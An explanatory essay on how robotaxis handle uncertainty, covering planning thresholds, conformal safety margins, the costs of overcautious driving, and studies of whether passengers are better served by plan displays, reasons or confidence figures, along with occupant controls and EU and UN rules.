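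A car can't delay a decision forever. In one junction scene, the software estimated that it would need 1.7 seconds to tell what other road users were going to do, but the fastest plan required the car to commit within 0.9 seconds. The planner switched to a slower plan that gave the car more time to decide.

Engineers also have to decide how confident the car must be before it treats a question as settled. Zheng and colleagues use 95% as an example of the level at which a planner might treat another driver's intention as known, and warn that this threshold is only as reliable as the calibration behind it. By the threshold formula, 95% would be far too low for a pedestrian, unless the car could still stop after guessing wrong.

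### Safety margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets safety margins without relying on the software's own confidence. Engineers take cases that the software did not train on, perhaps 99 recorded pedestrians, and measure how far each one ended up from the predicted position. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 90th smallest error, say 0.8 metres, and the planner treats everything within that distance of a predicted position as occupied. On average, at least 90% of new pedestrians will then end up inside the margin, provided they come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones.

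The method can also cover the vehicle's own movements. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses it to measure how far a vehicle strays from the path its planner's model predicts, then tightens the planner's limits to allow for the difference.

The guarantee is an average, so it can hold even when the margin works poorly for some groups. If one pedestrian in nine is a child, a margin that covers 95% of adults and only half of the children still covers 90% of pedestrians overall. Engineers also need more data for stricter guarantees, with at least 999 recorded cases for 99.9%. The guarantee no longer applies on a street that looks nothing like the recordings.

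Early results are encouraging but easy to overrate. *SafePath* (2025) added conformal prediction to a planner built on a large language model and reports an average collision rate of 0.13% on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, compared with 0.27% and 0.44% for two earlier planners. But in tests of this kind, a "collision" means that the planned path crossed the recorded position of something else. The planner's choices don't affect the situations it faces later in the test, so the test may miss errors that build up over a drive.

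### Cars without a separate estimate

This argument assumes that the car has a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, which some cars may lack. In an end-to-end system, engineers train all the stages together as one network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, call current systems of this kind "fundamentally uncertainty-blind" because the planner treats everything the earlier layers detect as reliable. Such a car has no good estimate to act on or to show its passengers.

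*Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a language model that gives a probability to each possible driving action. The system keeps every action above a set threshold and compares detailed paths for each, so it considers more options in an ambiguous scene than in a clear one. But a 90% probability for "keep going" only ranks that action above the others and doesn't mean there is a 10% chance of a crash.

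Ryu and colleagues added an estimate of the surroundings to a camera-only system. Their software maps the scene from above and scores each small patch for how safe it is to drive on. Uncertainty pulls the score towards 0.5, which means the software can't tell whether the patch is drivable. A patch with a 99% chance of being drivable scores 0.95, while one with an 87% chance scores only 0.66. The software then rates each possible path by its worst patch, so a single uncertain patch can lower the whole path's rating.

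On a set of especially difficult scenes, adding this uncertainty raised the driving score from 66.55 to 69.19 out of 100. Human driving scored 89.74. Across the full set of scenes, the finished system scored 84.26, barely more than the 83.96 of an earlier system that had the same type of planner but also used lidar. The other road users in the test did not react to the car. The method covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so it might give a confident score to a scene unlike anything in its training data, such as the woman behind her sheet of plywood.

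### From slowing down to refusing the trip

Easing off is the mildest response available to the car. It can also wait, ask remote assistance, stop altogether or decline the trip.

Each response has its own threshold. Suppose easing off does a tenth as much harm as ordinary braking. The formula then gives a threshold of about 0.01%, or somewhat more because easing off doesn't prevent every collision. An emergency stop with a lorry close behind might do 100 times as much harm as ordinary braking, which raises the threshold to about 9%. If there is a 5% chance that the woman steps out, the car therefore has good reason to ease off early but not to make an emergency stop.

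When the uncertainty is about what someone else will decide, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross, the car can wait to find out. It can also move to get a better view, for example by creeping forward past a parked van. McAllister and colleagues count it as an advantage of decision theory that the software can give a value to actions that reduce its uncertainty.

Both may fail to help with the woman behind the plywood, but a person looking at the camera feed would probably recognise the situation at once. Remote assistance suits this kind of epistemic uncertainty. But an answer takes at least a few seconds and needs a working connection, so the car has to slow down or stop somewhere safe before it requests help.

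A car that cannot continue, perhaps because a sensor has failed, has to reach a minimal risk condition. Zheng and colleagues find that planners mostly handle internal faults with fixed fallbacks that start once the system detects the fault, while researchers increasingly use branching plans to handle uncertainty about other road users. For unfamiliar scenes, researchers rely mainly on testing, without the mathematical guarantees they can offer for physical hazards. Stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing is dangerous, so the planner needs to keep a reasonable stopping place within reach throughout the trip.

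Declining the trip is the only response that comes before anyone is at risk. The company has minutes or hours to compare the forecast with the car's record in similar weather. But a passenger who is refused a ride in a snowstorm may drive herself instead. Refusing her would keep a possible crash off the company's record but might not make the road safer.

### The price of too much caution

McAllister and colleagues point out that a car that considered only collisions would never move. Milder versions of this problem occurred in the simulations. In the junction scene, the car with a single plan for the four most likely futures got stuck at the entrance.

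Shah and colleagues exaggerated the uncertainty given to a planner by multiplying the variance of HAICU's predictions by five, and the overall driving score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. When they cut the variance to a third of its original value, the score rose to 0.77, which suggests that the original predictions were too cautious. The car also got further along its route, but its average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds. These differences are small compared with the statistical error, but they are consistent with the worry that a planner can make more progress by driving less safely, and that the overall score may rise when it does.

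Sudden braking also endangers others. A driver following 14 metres behind the robotaxi at 50 km/h might take 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi stops at 6 m/s² and he then brakes equally hard, he will hit it, because he needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the robotaxi slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres before he matches its speed.

Much jerky driving happens because the car responds to risk too late. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 50 km/h while its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. A planner that ignored what might lie beyond the crest could not stop in time for a stationary car on the other side. A second version added a safety filter, a separate program that overrides the planner when a collision becomes possible. This version did nothing for two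 seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car over the hill. When the road was clear, it accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again. A third planner allowed for a hidden car from the start. It slowed down early, never needed the filter, and could still stop in time.

This result comes from a single simulated hill, and the simulation assumed that the car perfectly detected everything in view. Still, the second and third cars both prepared for the same hidden hazard, and only the second gave its passengers a rough ride.

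A car can also avoid needless caution by ignoring uncertainty that wouldn't change its plan, such as whether an object is a litter bin or a postbox. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* criticises earlier planners for treating nearly all uncertainty conservatively, and its own system runs simulations to identify the uncertainty that matters.

Even a well-judged slowdown will usually look unnecessary afterwards. If the 5% estimate is calibrated, the woman stays on the pavement 19 times out of 20, and the passenger notices only that the car braked for no apparent reason.

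## The case for showing plans and reasons instead of probabilities

When a robotaxi brakes for no apparent reason, its passengers probably wonder what it has detected and what it will do next. They can't learn either from a probability such as 5%, so supporters of a plan display want the car to show or announce something like "slowing for a pedestrian" and use the probability only in its planner.

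Colley and colleagues describe earlier research in which Wiegand and others asked 26 people to think aloud about unexpected driving. Their concerns included why the car behaved as it did, what it would do next and what it was capable of. A plan display can address the first two. Capability is harder to show with a plan, and supporters of confidence figures could fairly argue that those figures address it better.

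### Four messages about one pedestrian

The car could tell its passengers four different things about the woman at the kerb.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection | "Pedestrian on the right" |
| Plan | "Slowing to 30 km/h" |
| Reason | "She may step into the road" |
| Confidence | "5% chance that she steps out" |

A detection message lets passengers know that the car has detected a pedestrian, but not that it will respond. Showing the plan makes it clear that the braking is deliberate, without explaining what it is for. In practice, a detection often also serves as the reason, because most people who see "pedestrian" on the screen while the car slows down can work out why it is slowing.

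A reason can also convey doubt without a number. "She may step into the road" is vague, since it would be true at 5% or at 50%, but the car's plan gives passengers some idea of how serious the danger is. A car that eases off early is responding to a smaller or more distant danger than one that brakes hard.

The best argument for showing the plan is that the planner has already weighed the probability of a hazard against the harm it could cause. Passengers who see only percentages have to do this themselves, and they may well get it wrong. A message such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" gives them the result.

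### Explaining an unexpected slowdown

In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with an automatic braking function. *Information vs situation* (2025), a study from Uppsala University, summarises the results. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear why ("Obstacle ahead"), and they drove better when they did. Those who heard both messages drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

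These people were driving, so the effect on safety doesn't carry over to someone in the back of a robotaxi. Their preference for reasons might carry over, but "Obstacle ahead" is useful to a driver partly because the driver then knows where to look, and a passenger has less need to watch the road.

The Uppsala researchers tested a slowdown that seems to have no cause. In their suburban scenario, a car on an empty street suddenly slows to 20 km/h, and a school hidden by trees doesn't appear until the next scene. They showed this online to 206 people with driving licences, as computer-generated still images with a written story. Participants imagined themselves as drivers who could take over at any time. Half saw only a navigation map and the car's speed, while the other half saw all the data the car was processing and the action it recommended.

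During the slowdown, people with the fuller display trusted the car more and felt more comfortable. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the fuller display would be more comfortable about 64% of the time, counting each tie as half. This corresponds to an effect size of 0.278, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group scored above everyone in the other. Once the school came into view, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

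In a motorway scenario, the car made an emergency stop after another vehicle cut in, and everyone could see the cause. The fuller display raised trust about as much as it had in the suburb (0.201, against 0.214), but made no significant difference to comfort when the vehicle cut in. Only the comfort ratings support the idea that people want a reason most when they can't see one.

What happened on the road affected people's comfort more than the display did. Comfort differed between the motorway and the suburb by 0.61 in the first scenario people saw and by 0.75 in the second. The fuller display also had little effect on how much of the driving people would leave to the car, with a significant difference in only one of the six scenes. Because that display contained so much, the study can't separate the value of a reason from the value of everything else on the screen.

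Giving reasons doesn't always raise trust and can even lower it. *Information vs situation* also describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues (2020) that compared simple explanations, fuller ones that gave causes, and no explanations. In situations that seemed safe, trust was highest with the fuller explanations and lowest with none. In situations that seemed risky, the order reversed. In a simulator study by Mackay and colleagues (2020), drivers rated the car as trustworthy and safe whether it gave feedback only about surrounding vehicles or also about its own decisions.

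### Showing the car's planned path

A display can show the plan as a line on the road instead of in words. Colley and colleagues tested this in two online studies in which Americans watched a video and imagined riding in the car.

The first study looked for the best way to draw uncertainty. Each of the 280 participants watched one of 13 versions of a two-minute ride through a simulated city. In 12 versions, lines or cones on the road showed where the car and other vehicles would go. As the prediction became less certain, some of these markings turned from blue to red, some faded out, and some did both. The 13th version had no such markings.

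None of the 12 displays differed significantly from the plain video in trust, perceived safety or mental workload, but with only about 20 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Colley and colleagues conclude that colour conveys uncertainty best, but they also write that no display was clearly the best, and they chose the coloured line partly because of earlier research. People did understand the displays less well when the lines faded out. This is some evidence against drawing uncertain objects faintly, although a fading line is not quite the same as a faint pedestrian.

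For the second study, the researchers filmed a real drive and used working prediction and planning software to draw the paths. Each of the 238 participants saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among people who saw the car's own path and 3.41 among those who didn't, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. People who saw the car's path also rated its next move as slightly clearer (5.10 against 4.90 out of 7). However, a simpler test that compared all four groups found no significant difference in trust.

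Colley and colleagues also conclude, without support from their tests, that seeing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the groups, and the effect closest to significance was for showing the car's own path.

The planned path in this study also conveyed uncertainty, because its colour showed how certain the car was. One participant wrote that the colours raised doubts about whether the car could drive. Better evidence for showing a plan by itself comes from an earlier study by von Sawitzky and colleagues, which Colley and colleagues describe. Participants saw the car's intended path on a map, on a simulated view of the road or on both, with no indication of uncertainty, and their trust rose significantly.

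### Explanations for people who could not drive

Most of these participants were drivers or people watching a video at home. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment that came closer to a robotaxi ride. Forty people sat in a stationary mock-up of a vehicle and watched a recorded drive of almost nine minutes on screens in place of windows. They could not intervene. In the recording, a delivery driver stepped out from behind a truck, a cyclist held up traffic, and people in parked cars opened their doors.

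Half of the participants saw no explanations. The other half saw coloured lights, short texts and graphics laid over the road, which showed what the vehicle had detected and where it would go. This second group rated the vehicle as easier to understand (5.82 out of 7, against 5.15) and felt more in control (3.70 against 2.70), although they could not control it. They did not feel significantly safer (5.45 against 5.23), perhaps because people feel little danger when watching a video.

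The explanations improved the experience, but only from negative to neutral. The average score rose from −1.00 to −0.17 on a questionnaire where scores below −0.8 count as negative and scores above 0.8 as positive.

In interviews, 13 of the 20 people without explanations found some of the vehicle's reactions unclear, compared with 7 of the 20 who had them. But 12 people with explanations complained that the vehicle was slow to detect situations, compared with only 2 without them. People without explanations were more likely to call the driving slow and cautious. The explanations made people's complaints more specific and possibly fairer.

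In another of Schneider's experiments, lights and a miniature view of the surroundings each improved the experience, but text, sound and vibration did not when used alone. A company that replaced its screen with spoken messages such as "slowing for a pedestrian" might therefore lose much of the benefit.

According to Colley and colleagues, the planned path in the 2021 experiment became paler in unclear situations, so even this display hinted at uncertainty. None of these experiments gave one group a plan and another a confidence figure. They support telling passengers something and give some support to including the plan, but they can't show whether a plan works better than a probability.

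### When the car explains a mistake

An explanation is easy to give when the car is right. Schneider's fourth experiment tested what happens when the car is wrong but nobody is in danger (Schneider, Hois and colleagues, 2023, *Don't fail me! The Level 5 Autonomous Driving Information Dilemma*).

The 113 online participants watched a ride in which the car first correctly handled a crosswalk and two green traffic lights. It then made three mistakes: it waited 10 seconds for a person beside a crosswalk who didn't intend to cross, stopped behind parked cars as if they were the end of a traffic jam, and stopped for an advertising poster that showed a stop sign. Everyone saw a short message at each event, such as "I have spotted a stop sign." A group of 69 could also request a picture and, after the mistakes, a fuller explanation, but the other 44 could not.

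After each event, participants said whether they would have liked to take over the driving, which nobody can do in a Level 5 car. They wanted to in 72% of cases where the car made a mistake and 22% of cases where it didn't. After mistakes, the figure was almost the same for people who could request the extra detail (71%) as for those who could not (73%). The option made people feel more in control but did not significantly change how safe they felt or how transparent they found the car.

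Explanations generally help passengers, but an explanation of a mistake exposes the mistake. Schneider calls this an information dilemma. For example, if the car reports a stop sign that a passenger can see is on a poster, the passenger learns that the car can't tell the difference.

A confidence figure would not necessarily avoid the problem. Software that mistakes a poster for a stop sign may be very confident about it, and showing "stop sign, 98%" would make the mistake look even more foolish. The figure would help only if the software's confidence had dropped. In that case the screen could truthfully say "I'm not sure whether this is a real stop sign" instead, which passengers would probably find easier to understand than "61%". Schneider's study didn't test a message like that.

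### What Waymo's passengers see

Waymo's screens have long been closer to a plan display than to a confidence display. In 2017, Fortune described two screens in Waymo's minivans that showed the route, other vehicles and objects in the road, with the most emphasis on pedestrians and cyclists. Trees and buildings appeared only every five seconds or so. Built In's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* describes a rider on a later driverless trip watching an animated street with cars, traffic lights and pedestrians. Google Design says the screen highlights the car's route, puts white spotlights on pedestrians, and shows when someone is in a wheelchair or on crutches.

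In the case of the woman at the kerb, the spotlight on a screen like this shows passengers that the car has detected her. The highlighted route shows them part of the plan, which is where the car will go. If the car brakes, they have to infer why.

Waymo is giving passengers more to do than watch the road. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) announced its first major redesign of the screens in years, for a new vehicle called the Ojai. The content of the cabin's three screens depends on who is sitting where. A passenger riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full set of controls, while the other two screens may show a simple trip status or media. A setting called Calm Mode dims the passenger's screen and shows very little trip information. The older Jaguars won't get the update, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi*.

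Waymo's announcement mentions trip information, music and cabin controls, but no confidence figure. Some Waymo screens may have displayed one, but the company advertises a "lean-back" ride, which suggests it doesn't want passengers to watch the car's confidence.

The Ojai also has a voice assistant, Google's Gemini, which can adjust the temperature, talk about the journey, explain how Waymo works and pass on a request to pull over. It can't explain why the car has just braked, because Waymo keeps it separate from the driving software and gives it no real-time driving data. It could say that Waymo cars slow down for pedestrians, but not whether this car slowed for one.

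One good reason for the separation is that a language model with access to the driving data could still give a plausible but false explanation, which passengers would have trouble spotting. But a company could connect the assistant to a short log that the planner itself writes, with entries such as "speed reduced, pedestrian, right kerb", and let it read out only those entries. Passengers would get reasons on request, and the assistant would still have no influence on the driving.

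### When to explain

People differ in how much they want to know. Before their online study, the Uppsala researchers asked a small group of potential users to design a display together, and the group came up with two designs. Some wanted little more than a navigation map, with messages only in an emergency. Others wanted to be able to check at any moment how the car was interpreting the scene, and considered this crucial to trusting it. Colley and colleagues cite 56 interviews by Wintersberger and others, in which people wanted less feedback in situations where they trusted the car more.

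Offering detail on request can suit both groups. In Schneider's fourth experiment, people asked for more information 46% of the time when the car made a mistake and 26% of the time when it decided correctly. Schneider suggests that a company could use a rise in requests to find places where its cars behave strangely. These requests may be more valuable than the explanations, because a car that mistakes a poster for a stop sign doesn't detect its error, but its passengers often do.

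Even after the mistakes, however, people asked for an explanation less than half of the time. Some may not have cared, but others may have been puzzled and not asked. A car could reach them by giving a reason automatically after an odd manoeuvre and otherwise staying quiet. Schneider describes a study by Flohr and colleagues (2023) in which participants preferred information that depended on the situation to a display that was always on. Giving reasons only when needed would also suit something like Calm Mode. The screen could stay almost empty until the car brakes sharply, then show "braked for a cyclist" for a few seconds.

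A driver needs warning before a manoeuvre, but a passenger can understand it just as well if the explanation comes a moment later. In Schneider's 2021 experiment, people who had ridden without explanations could look up the reasons afterwards in a phone app. Their rating of how easy the vehicle was to understand rose from 5.15 to 5.93, about the same as for people who had explanations during the ride. Still, in Wiegand and colleagues' think-aloud study, most participants chose to ask during the ride rather than later, and few people would want to wait until the end of a trip to learn why the car had stopped on a bridge.

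Deciding which manoeuvres are odd is harder. Sensors can easily detect sharp braking, but a car that waits 10 seconds beside an empty crosswalk has made no sudden movement. The company could add simple rules, such as having the car explain any stop longer than five seconds that isn't at a red light or in a queue. The car would then need to identify red lights and queues correctly, which is what it failed to do with the parked cars.

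Companies can also warn passengers before the trip. If heavy snow is forecast, the app could say, "The car may have to stop and wait on this trip. Delays of 20 minutes are possible." None of the experiments here tested a notice like this, but it would reach the passenger while she can still take a train. It would also tell her about her arrival time, which she cares about more than the software's confidence in identifying an object.

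A number might work well in such a notice, for example "About 1 in 20 trips in this weather is interrupted." This probability describes whole trips, and the company can check it against its records. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 comparable trips. A large robotaxi service could collect those quickly in ordinary rain, but perhaps not in a rare blizzard. Someone who prefers plans to probabilities during the ride can therefore still support giving passengers some numbers beforehand.

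### Displays that look more certain than the car

A plan display has to leave things out. In the second study by Colley and colleagues, the software calculated six possible futures for each vehicle, but the display drew only the most likely one to avoid clutter. A colour gradient still showed some of the uncertainty. Without it, passengers would have seen one line per vehicle and no sign of the other five futures.

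Waymo has tidied its display too. Google Design explains that an earlier version drew nearby traffic with the laser points from the car's sensors. Lasers reflect only off the sides of a vehicle that face the sensors, so the drawings looked half-finished, almost like an error. The designers worried that riders would doubt how well the car understood its surroundings, so they replaced the points with flat blue rectangles.

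Replacing the laser points with a rectangle could easily have corrected a false impression. If the software is quite confident that a few dozen points come from a whole vehicle, as it may be, the rectangle represents that more accurately than the points did. But the designers said they were worried about doubt, and the same clean rectangle would mislead passengers if the car also drew it around something it had barely detected.

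Displays can make people rate the same driving more highly. In the study with real footage, people who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles rated the car higher for braking and accelerating (5.67 out of 7, against 5.24) and for steering (5.93 against 5.51). All the participants watched the same drive, and a member of the research team, not an automated system, drove the car throughout.

Schneider's third experiment produced a similar effect on purpose. Each of the 42 participants watched a recorded motorway drive, chose a moderate or a racy style, and watched the same recording again with different effects. In the moderate version, a panel covered the nearest and fastest-moving part of the road, blue lights drifted slowly along the ceiling, the engine was quieter, and the seat was reclined. People who chose this version felt safer and more in control than they had the first time. Having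 a choice may have caused part of the effect, but a company could use similar methods to make a car that drives too fast feel gentle.

Supporters of plan displays argue that passengers can check the display against the view from the window. If a pedestrian at the kerb isn't on the screen, the car may have missed her. A confidence figure wouldn't reveal this, because the software can't compute one for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. But the check works only for passengers who are looking at both the screen and the street, and it tests only detection. If the software labels a pedestrian correctly and predicts that she will stay put, the screen looks the same whether or not that prediction is reliable.

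A fair test would put the same display in a reliable car and an unreliable one, and check whether people trusted the unreliable car less. Colley and colleagues did not make a comparison like this, but they acknowledge that one is needed. Until someone makes it, higher trust ratings are weak evidence for any plan display, including those already on the road.

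## Whether a confidence figure gives a passenger any control

In Schneider's 2021 experiment, people who saw explanations felt more in control of a vehicle they couldn't control at all. A confidence figure might have the same effect, so asking passengers how much control they feel won't show whether the figure gives them any.

A confidence figure gives a passenger control over an outcome only if she can do something to change the outcome, has enough time to do it after seeing the figure, and chooses better with the figure than she would have without it. A passenger who feels sick and asks the car to stop has control over her trip, but the figure does not give her that control, because she would have made the same request whether it showed 97% or 60%.

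### Two seconds at the kerb

The car is 30 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 50 km/h, so it will reach her in about 2.2 seconds. The passenger spends the first second reading "5%" and then has to react. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, allow approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to respond when a driverless car turns into its path. Using that as a rough guide, the passenger would need 2.5 seconds to read and react, and by then the car would have passed the pedestrian. A passenger who isn't watching the road would need even longer.

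Suppose the number turned red and the passenger reacted 1.5 seconds later, without reading it. The car would then be about 9 metres from the pedestrian. A robotaxi passenger has no brake pedal, but even if she had one and braked firmly at 6 m/s², the car would still be travelling at about 33 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

The car can respond much sooner. For cars whose occupants are seated and belted, the EU rules assume that the car starts to brake within 0.1 seconds and that the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to reach their full 6 m/s². The shortest warning with which it must still avoid a collision is then, in seconds,

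0.1 + 0.3 / 2 + speed / (2 × 6)

with the speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h this comes to 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The car has to avoid anyone who enters its lane with at least that much time left, as long as the person was visible for 0.72 seconds beforehand. If a person with a 1.5-second reaction time had to start the braking instead, the result would be 2.81 seconds, or 39 metres, which is further away than the pedestrian is.

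The figure also fails the third condition. Because the car should start slowing down at a chance far below 5%, a passenger who understood the figure perfectly would want what the planner is already doing. Anything else she knew about the pedestrian wouldn't come from the figure, so the figure is of no use to her in this case.

### An evening with fog

A figure can be worth a lot more before the trip. Suppose there is fog on 10% of evenings. In fog, a robotaxi has a 40% chance of stopping partway and leaving its passenger stranded, and on other evenings the chance is 1%. Being stranded costs her 60 minutes. She could take an ordinary taxi instead, which always gets there but costs her an extra 10 minutes. (All these numbers are invented.)

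| Her policy | Loss in fog | Loss without fog | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ride | 24 min | 0.6 min | 2.94 min |
| Always take the other taxi | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Check for fog, then choose | 10 min | 0.6 min | 1.54 min |

Without information about the fog, her best policy is to ride every evening, which loses her an average of 2.94 minutes. If she knows about the fog, she can take the other taxi on foggy evenings and cut the average loss to 1.54 minutes. The information saves her 14 minutes on the one evening in ten that is foggy, or 1.40 minutes per evening on average.

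She can see the fog from her window, so she may not need the company to tell her about it, but she can't see that her chance of being stranded in it is 40%. If she thought the chance was only 5%, she would expect to lose 3 minutes by riding and would get into the robotaxi. The company has the records to correct her. But if it told her 10%, she would expect to lose 6 minutes and would still ride, so the inaccurate figure would help her no more than silence.

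The company could make the choice for her by refusing trips in fog, but it doesn't know how much she would lose from a delay. She should switch taxis when the chance of being stranded exceeds 10/60, or about 17%. For someone who would miss a flight and lose five hours, the threshold is about 3%. For someone who would lose only 20 minutes, it is 50%, so that passenger should ride even in the fog. These passengers can see the same figure, choose differently and all be right. At the kerb, by contrast, a mistake would mostly harm the pedestrian, whose risk shouldn't depend on whether the passenger has a flight to catch.

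Forecasts are rarely perfect, and their errors can remove most of the benefit. Suppose a forecast predicts 80% of foggy evenings and wrongly predicts fog on 10% of clear ones. More than half of its warnings would then be false. A passenger who followed it would lose 2.67 minutes on average, so it would save her only 0.27 minutes, or about 16 seconds, an evening. She would still be right to follow it, but she might reasonably decide not to bother checking it.

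The figure's usefulness also changes during the trip. If fog comes down when the passenger is halfway home, she can no longer choose the other taxi, but she might get out at a railway station on the way. If the rest of the route is likely to be a problem, a warning two minutes before the station meets all three conditions, but the same warning two minutes after it may be useless.

### What riders can ask the car to do

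Riders in a robotaxi such as a Waymo can ask the car to pull over, change the destination or call support staff. These are all requests, and the car still chooses where and when to stop. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs about 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and longer if it first has to find a safe place. A passenger can therefore use these controls for a problem that lasts minutes, such as illness, a wrong address or worsening weather, but not for a pedestrian who might step out in two seconds.

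*Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. After a wrong turn, a rider has time to call support or change the destination, and she can spot the mistake on the map without a confidence figure. A sudden stop is over before she can react. In a crash, the support button is useful only afterwards.

A live confidence figure might even lead passengers to use these controls badly. Suppose the car's confidence falls in fog on a fast road and the passenger asks it to stop. Stopping there may be more dangerous than continuing slowly, because the drivers behind can't see far either. The car could sensibly wait until it reaches a lay-by, but the passenger would then have a worrying number and a button that did nothing for several minutes. If the car stopped immediately, she would have real control but might make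 things worse.

The car can share its uncertainty more usefully when the passenger knows the answer. For example, a car approaching a hospital with two entrances might be 60% confident that its passenger wants the left one. It can ask her which one she wants, and she doesn't need to see the 60% figure to answer. The question gives her control because she can answer it, the car can wait at the kerb while she thinks, and she knows where her appointment is.

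### People who could decide for an unsure car

Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022), in *Can you rely on me?*, tested a scene much like the one at the kerb. In a driving simulator, 49 participants received a message that the automated vehicle was uncertain what a pedestrian would do, and they could enter their own decision to stop or drive through. Some versions of the display showed the vehicle's intended decision with a confidence value, while the baseline version left this value out.

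Participants took longer to enter a decision when they could see the vehicle's pending decision and its confidence, and they took longest when the confidence was low. They also trusted this system less than the baseline and found it less usable.

The delay makes sense if people were using the figure. Someone who sees high confidence can go along with the car, but someone who sees low confidence has to judge the pedestrian for herself, with an extra number to think about. The longest delays therefore come when the car most needs help. If the car has already stopped to wait for an answer, the delay matters little, but if it is 30 metres from the pedestrian and still moving, the answer may come too late.

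A later simulator study by the same researchers, *Increasing system transparency through confidence information in cooperative, automated driving* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2025), found some evidence that slower decisions can be better. People tended to take longer when the display included a decision and a level of confidence. Showing the car's decision made participants significantly slower, but it also made their own decisions more accurate.

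That is good evidence that information about the car can improve a human choice, but the improvement came from showing the car's decision, which is closer to a plan display than to a confidence figure. Passengers' ratings are a poor guide to how much control a display gives them. Participants rated all the displays positively for trust and usability but scored the baseline significantly higher, even though seeing the car's decision would have helped them choose correctly.

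If seeing the car's decision makes people's choices more accurate but slower, whether to show it depends on the time available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take two seconds to choose without seeing the decision and are right 80% of the time, but take three seconds and are right 90% of the time when they see it. The car should show its decision if it can wait three seconds, but not if it will reach a pedestrian in 2.2 seconds, because the passenger would then choose too late.

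A faster way to convey uncertainty might reduce the delay. *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared visual, auditory and vibrating signals with a baseline in a virtual reality simulator, where 34 people had to cooperate with the automated system in critical traffic situations. Sound and vibration improved trust, the overall experience and how safe people felt. Participants also put less effort into another task when the system communicated its confidence, presumably because they were paying more attention to the traffic.

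The rise in trust seems to conflict with the 2022 result, but the displays and tasks differed, and people may find a sound easier to deal with than a number they have to read while deciding. However, neither trust nor perceived safety measures control, and these participants were there to help the car, unlike robotaxi passengers.

### Optional buttons in a fully automated car

The participants in these studies had a job to do. Those in a Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), were closer to robotaxi passengers, because they were offered controls in a simulated Level 5 car that didn't need their help. The 36 participants took three virtual reality rides. The first had no controls, the second had two buttons, and the third had the buttons and spoken or written explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead". None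 of the rides included a confidence figure.

One button made the car drive more carefully, slowing it down for seven seconds. If the car was standing still, the same button made it creep forward. The other button made the car do the opposite of what it was doing. Pressing it stopped a moving car, but if the car was stopping for an obstacle, pressing it made the car drive on.

According to Avgousti, the buttons significantly increased trust among people who viewed them positively. The evidence is weak because he measured trust only once, after the third ride, so he couldn't compare trust with and without buttons. Instead, he compared 17 people who commented positively on the buttons with the 19 others. The first group's trust averaged 5.03 out of 7 and the second group's 4.35, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

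People who liked the buttons might have trusted the car without them. In the same data, people who were more comfortable with automation before the experiment tended to trust the car more. Everyone also took the rides in the same order, so they had been riding in the simulator for about 20 minutes by the time they rated their trust.

Twelve of the 36 participants preferred the ride with no controls to the ride with buttons alone. Others found the buttons reassuring, including one who reported hardly using them but said they brought peace of mind. Another participant was sometimes unsure whether pressing a button would change anything.

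During the ten-minute third ride, passengers pressed the buttons about seven times on average, although there were only five obstacles and the car could handle all of them. Many of these presses probably did no harm, and wanting a gentler ride is a fair reason to press a button. But a button that can force a car past an obstacle gives a passenger real control without making her any better at using it. A company that wanted to offer only safe choices could keep the button for slowing down and leave out the one for overriding a stop.

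### What the rules give occupants

A 2022 EU regulation gives occupants of a fully automated vehicle very little direct control over how it drives. The vehicle may allow manual driving for maintenance or after it has stopped itself, but only at up to 6 km/h, about a brisk walking pace. A car that people can drive faster than that counts as a "dual mode" vehicle. Occupants must still be able to request a stop and, if the company relies on remote operators, to call a remote operator.

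The manufacturer must also write a manual that includes instructions for occupants in case of a failure or a request from the system. It has to make the manual available to the owner, the operators and the authorities, but passengers aren't on that list, so a robotaxi passenger would depend on the company to pass on the instructions. After a crash, an operator on board or at a remote site has to approve the restart, even if the passenger is willing to continue, according to a summary of the rules by DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate.

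The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a recent amendment, adds a test, only for cars with automated valet parking, in which a person inside the car operates its controls. The car then has to carry on "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", so the manufacturer has considerable influence over how much effect the person's action has.

The new UN rules are broader. In June, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after the vote. The January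 date is more plausible because it comes from a named official involved in the process.

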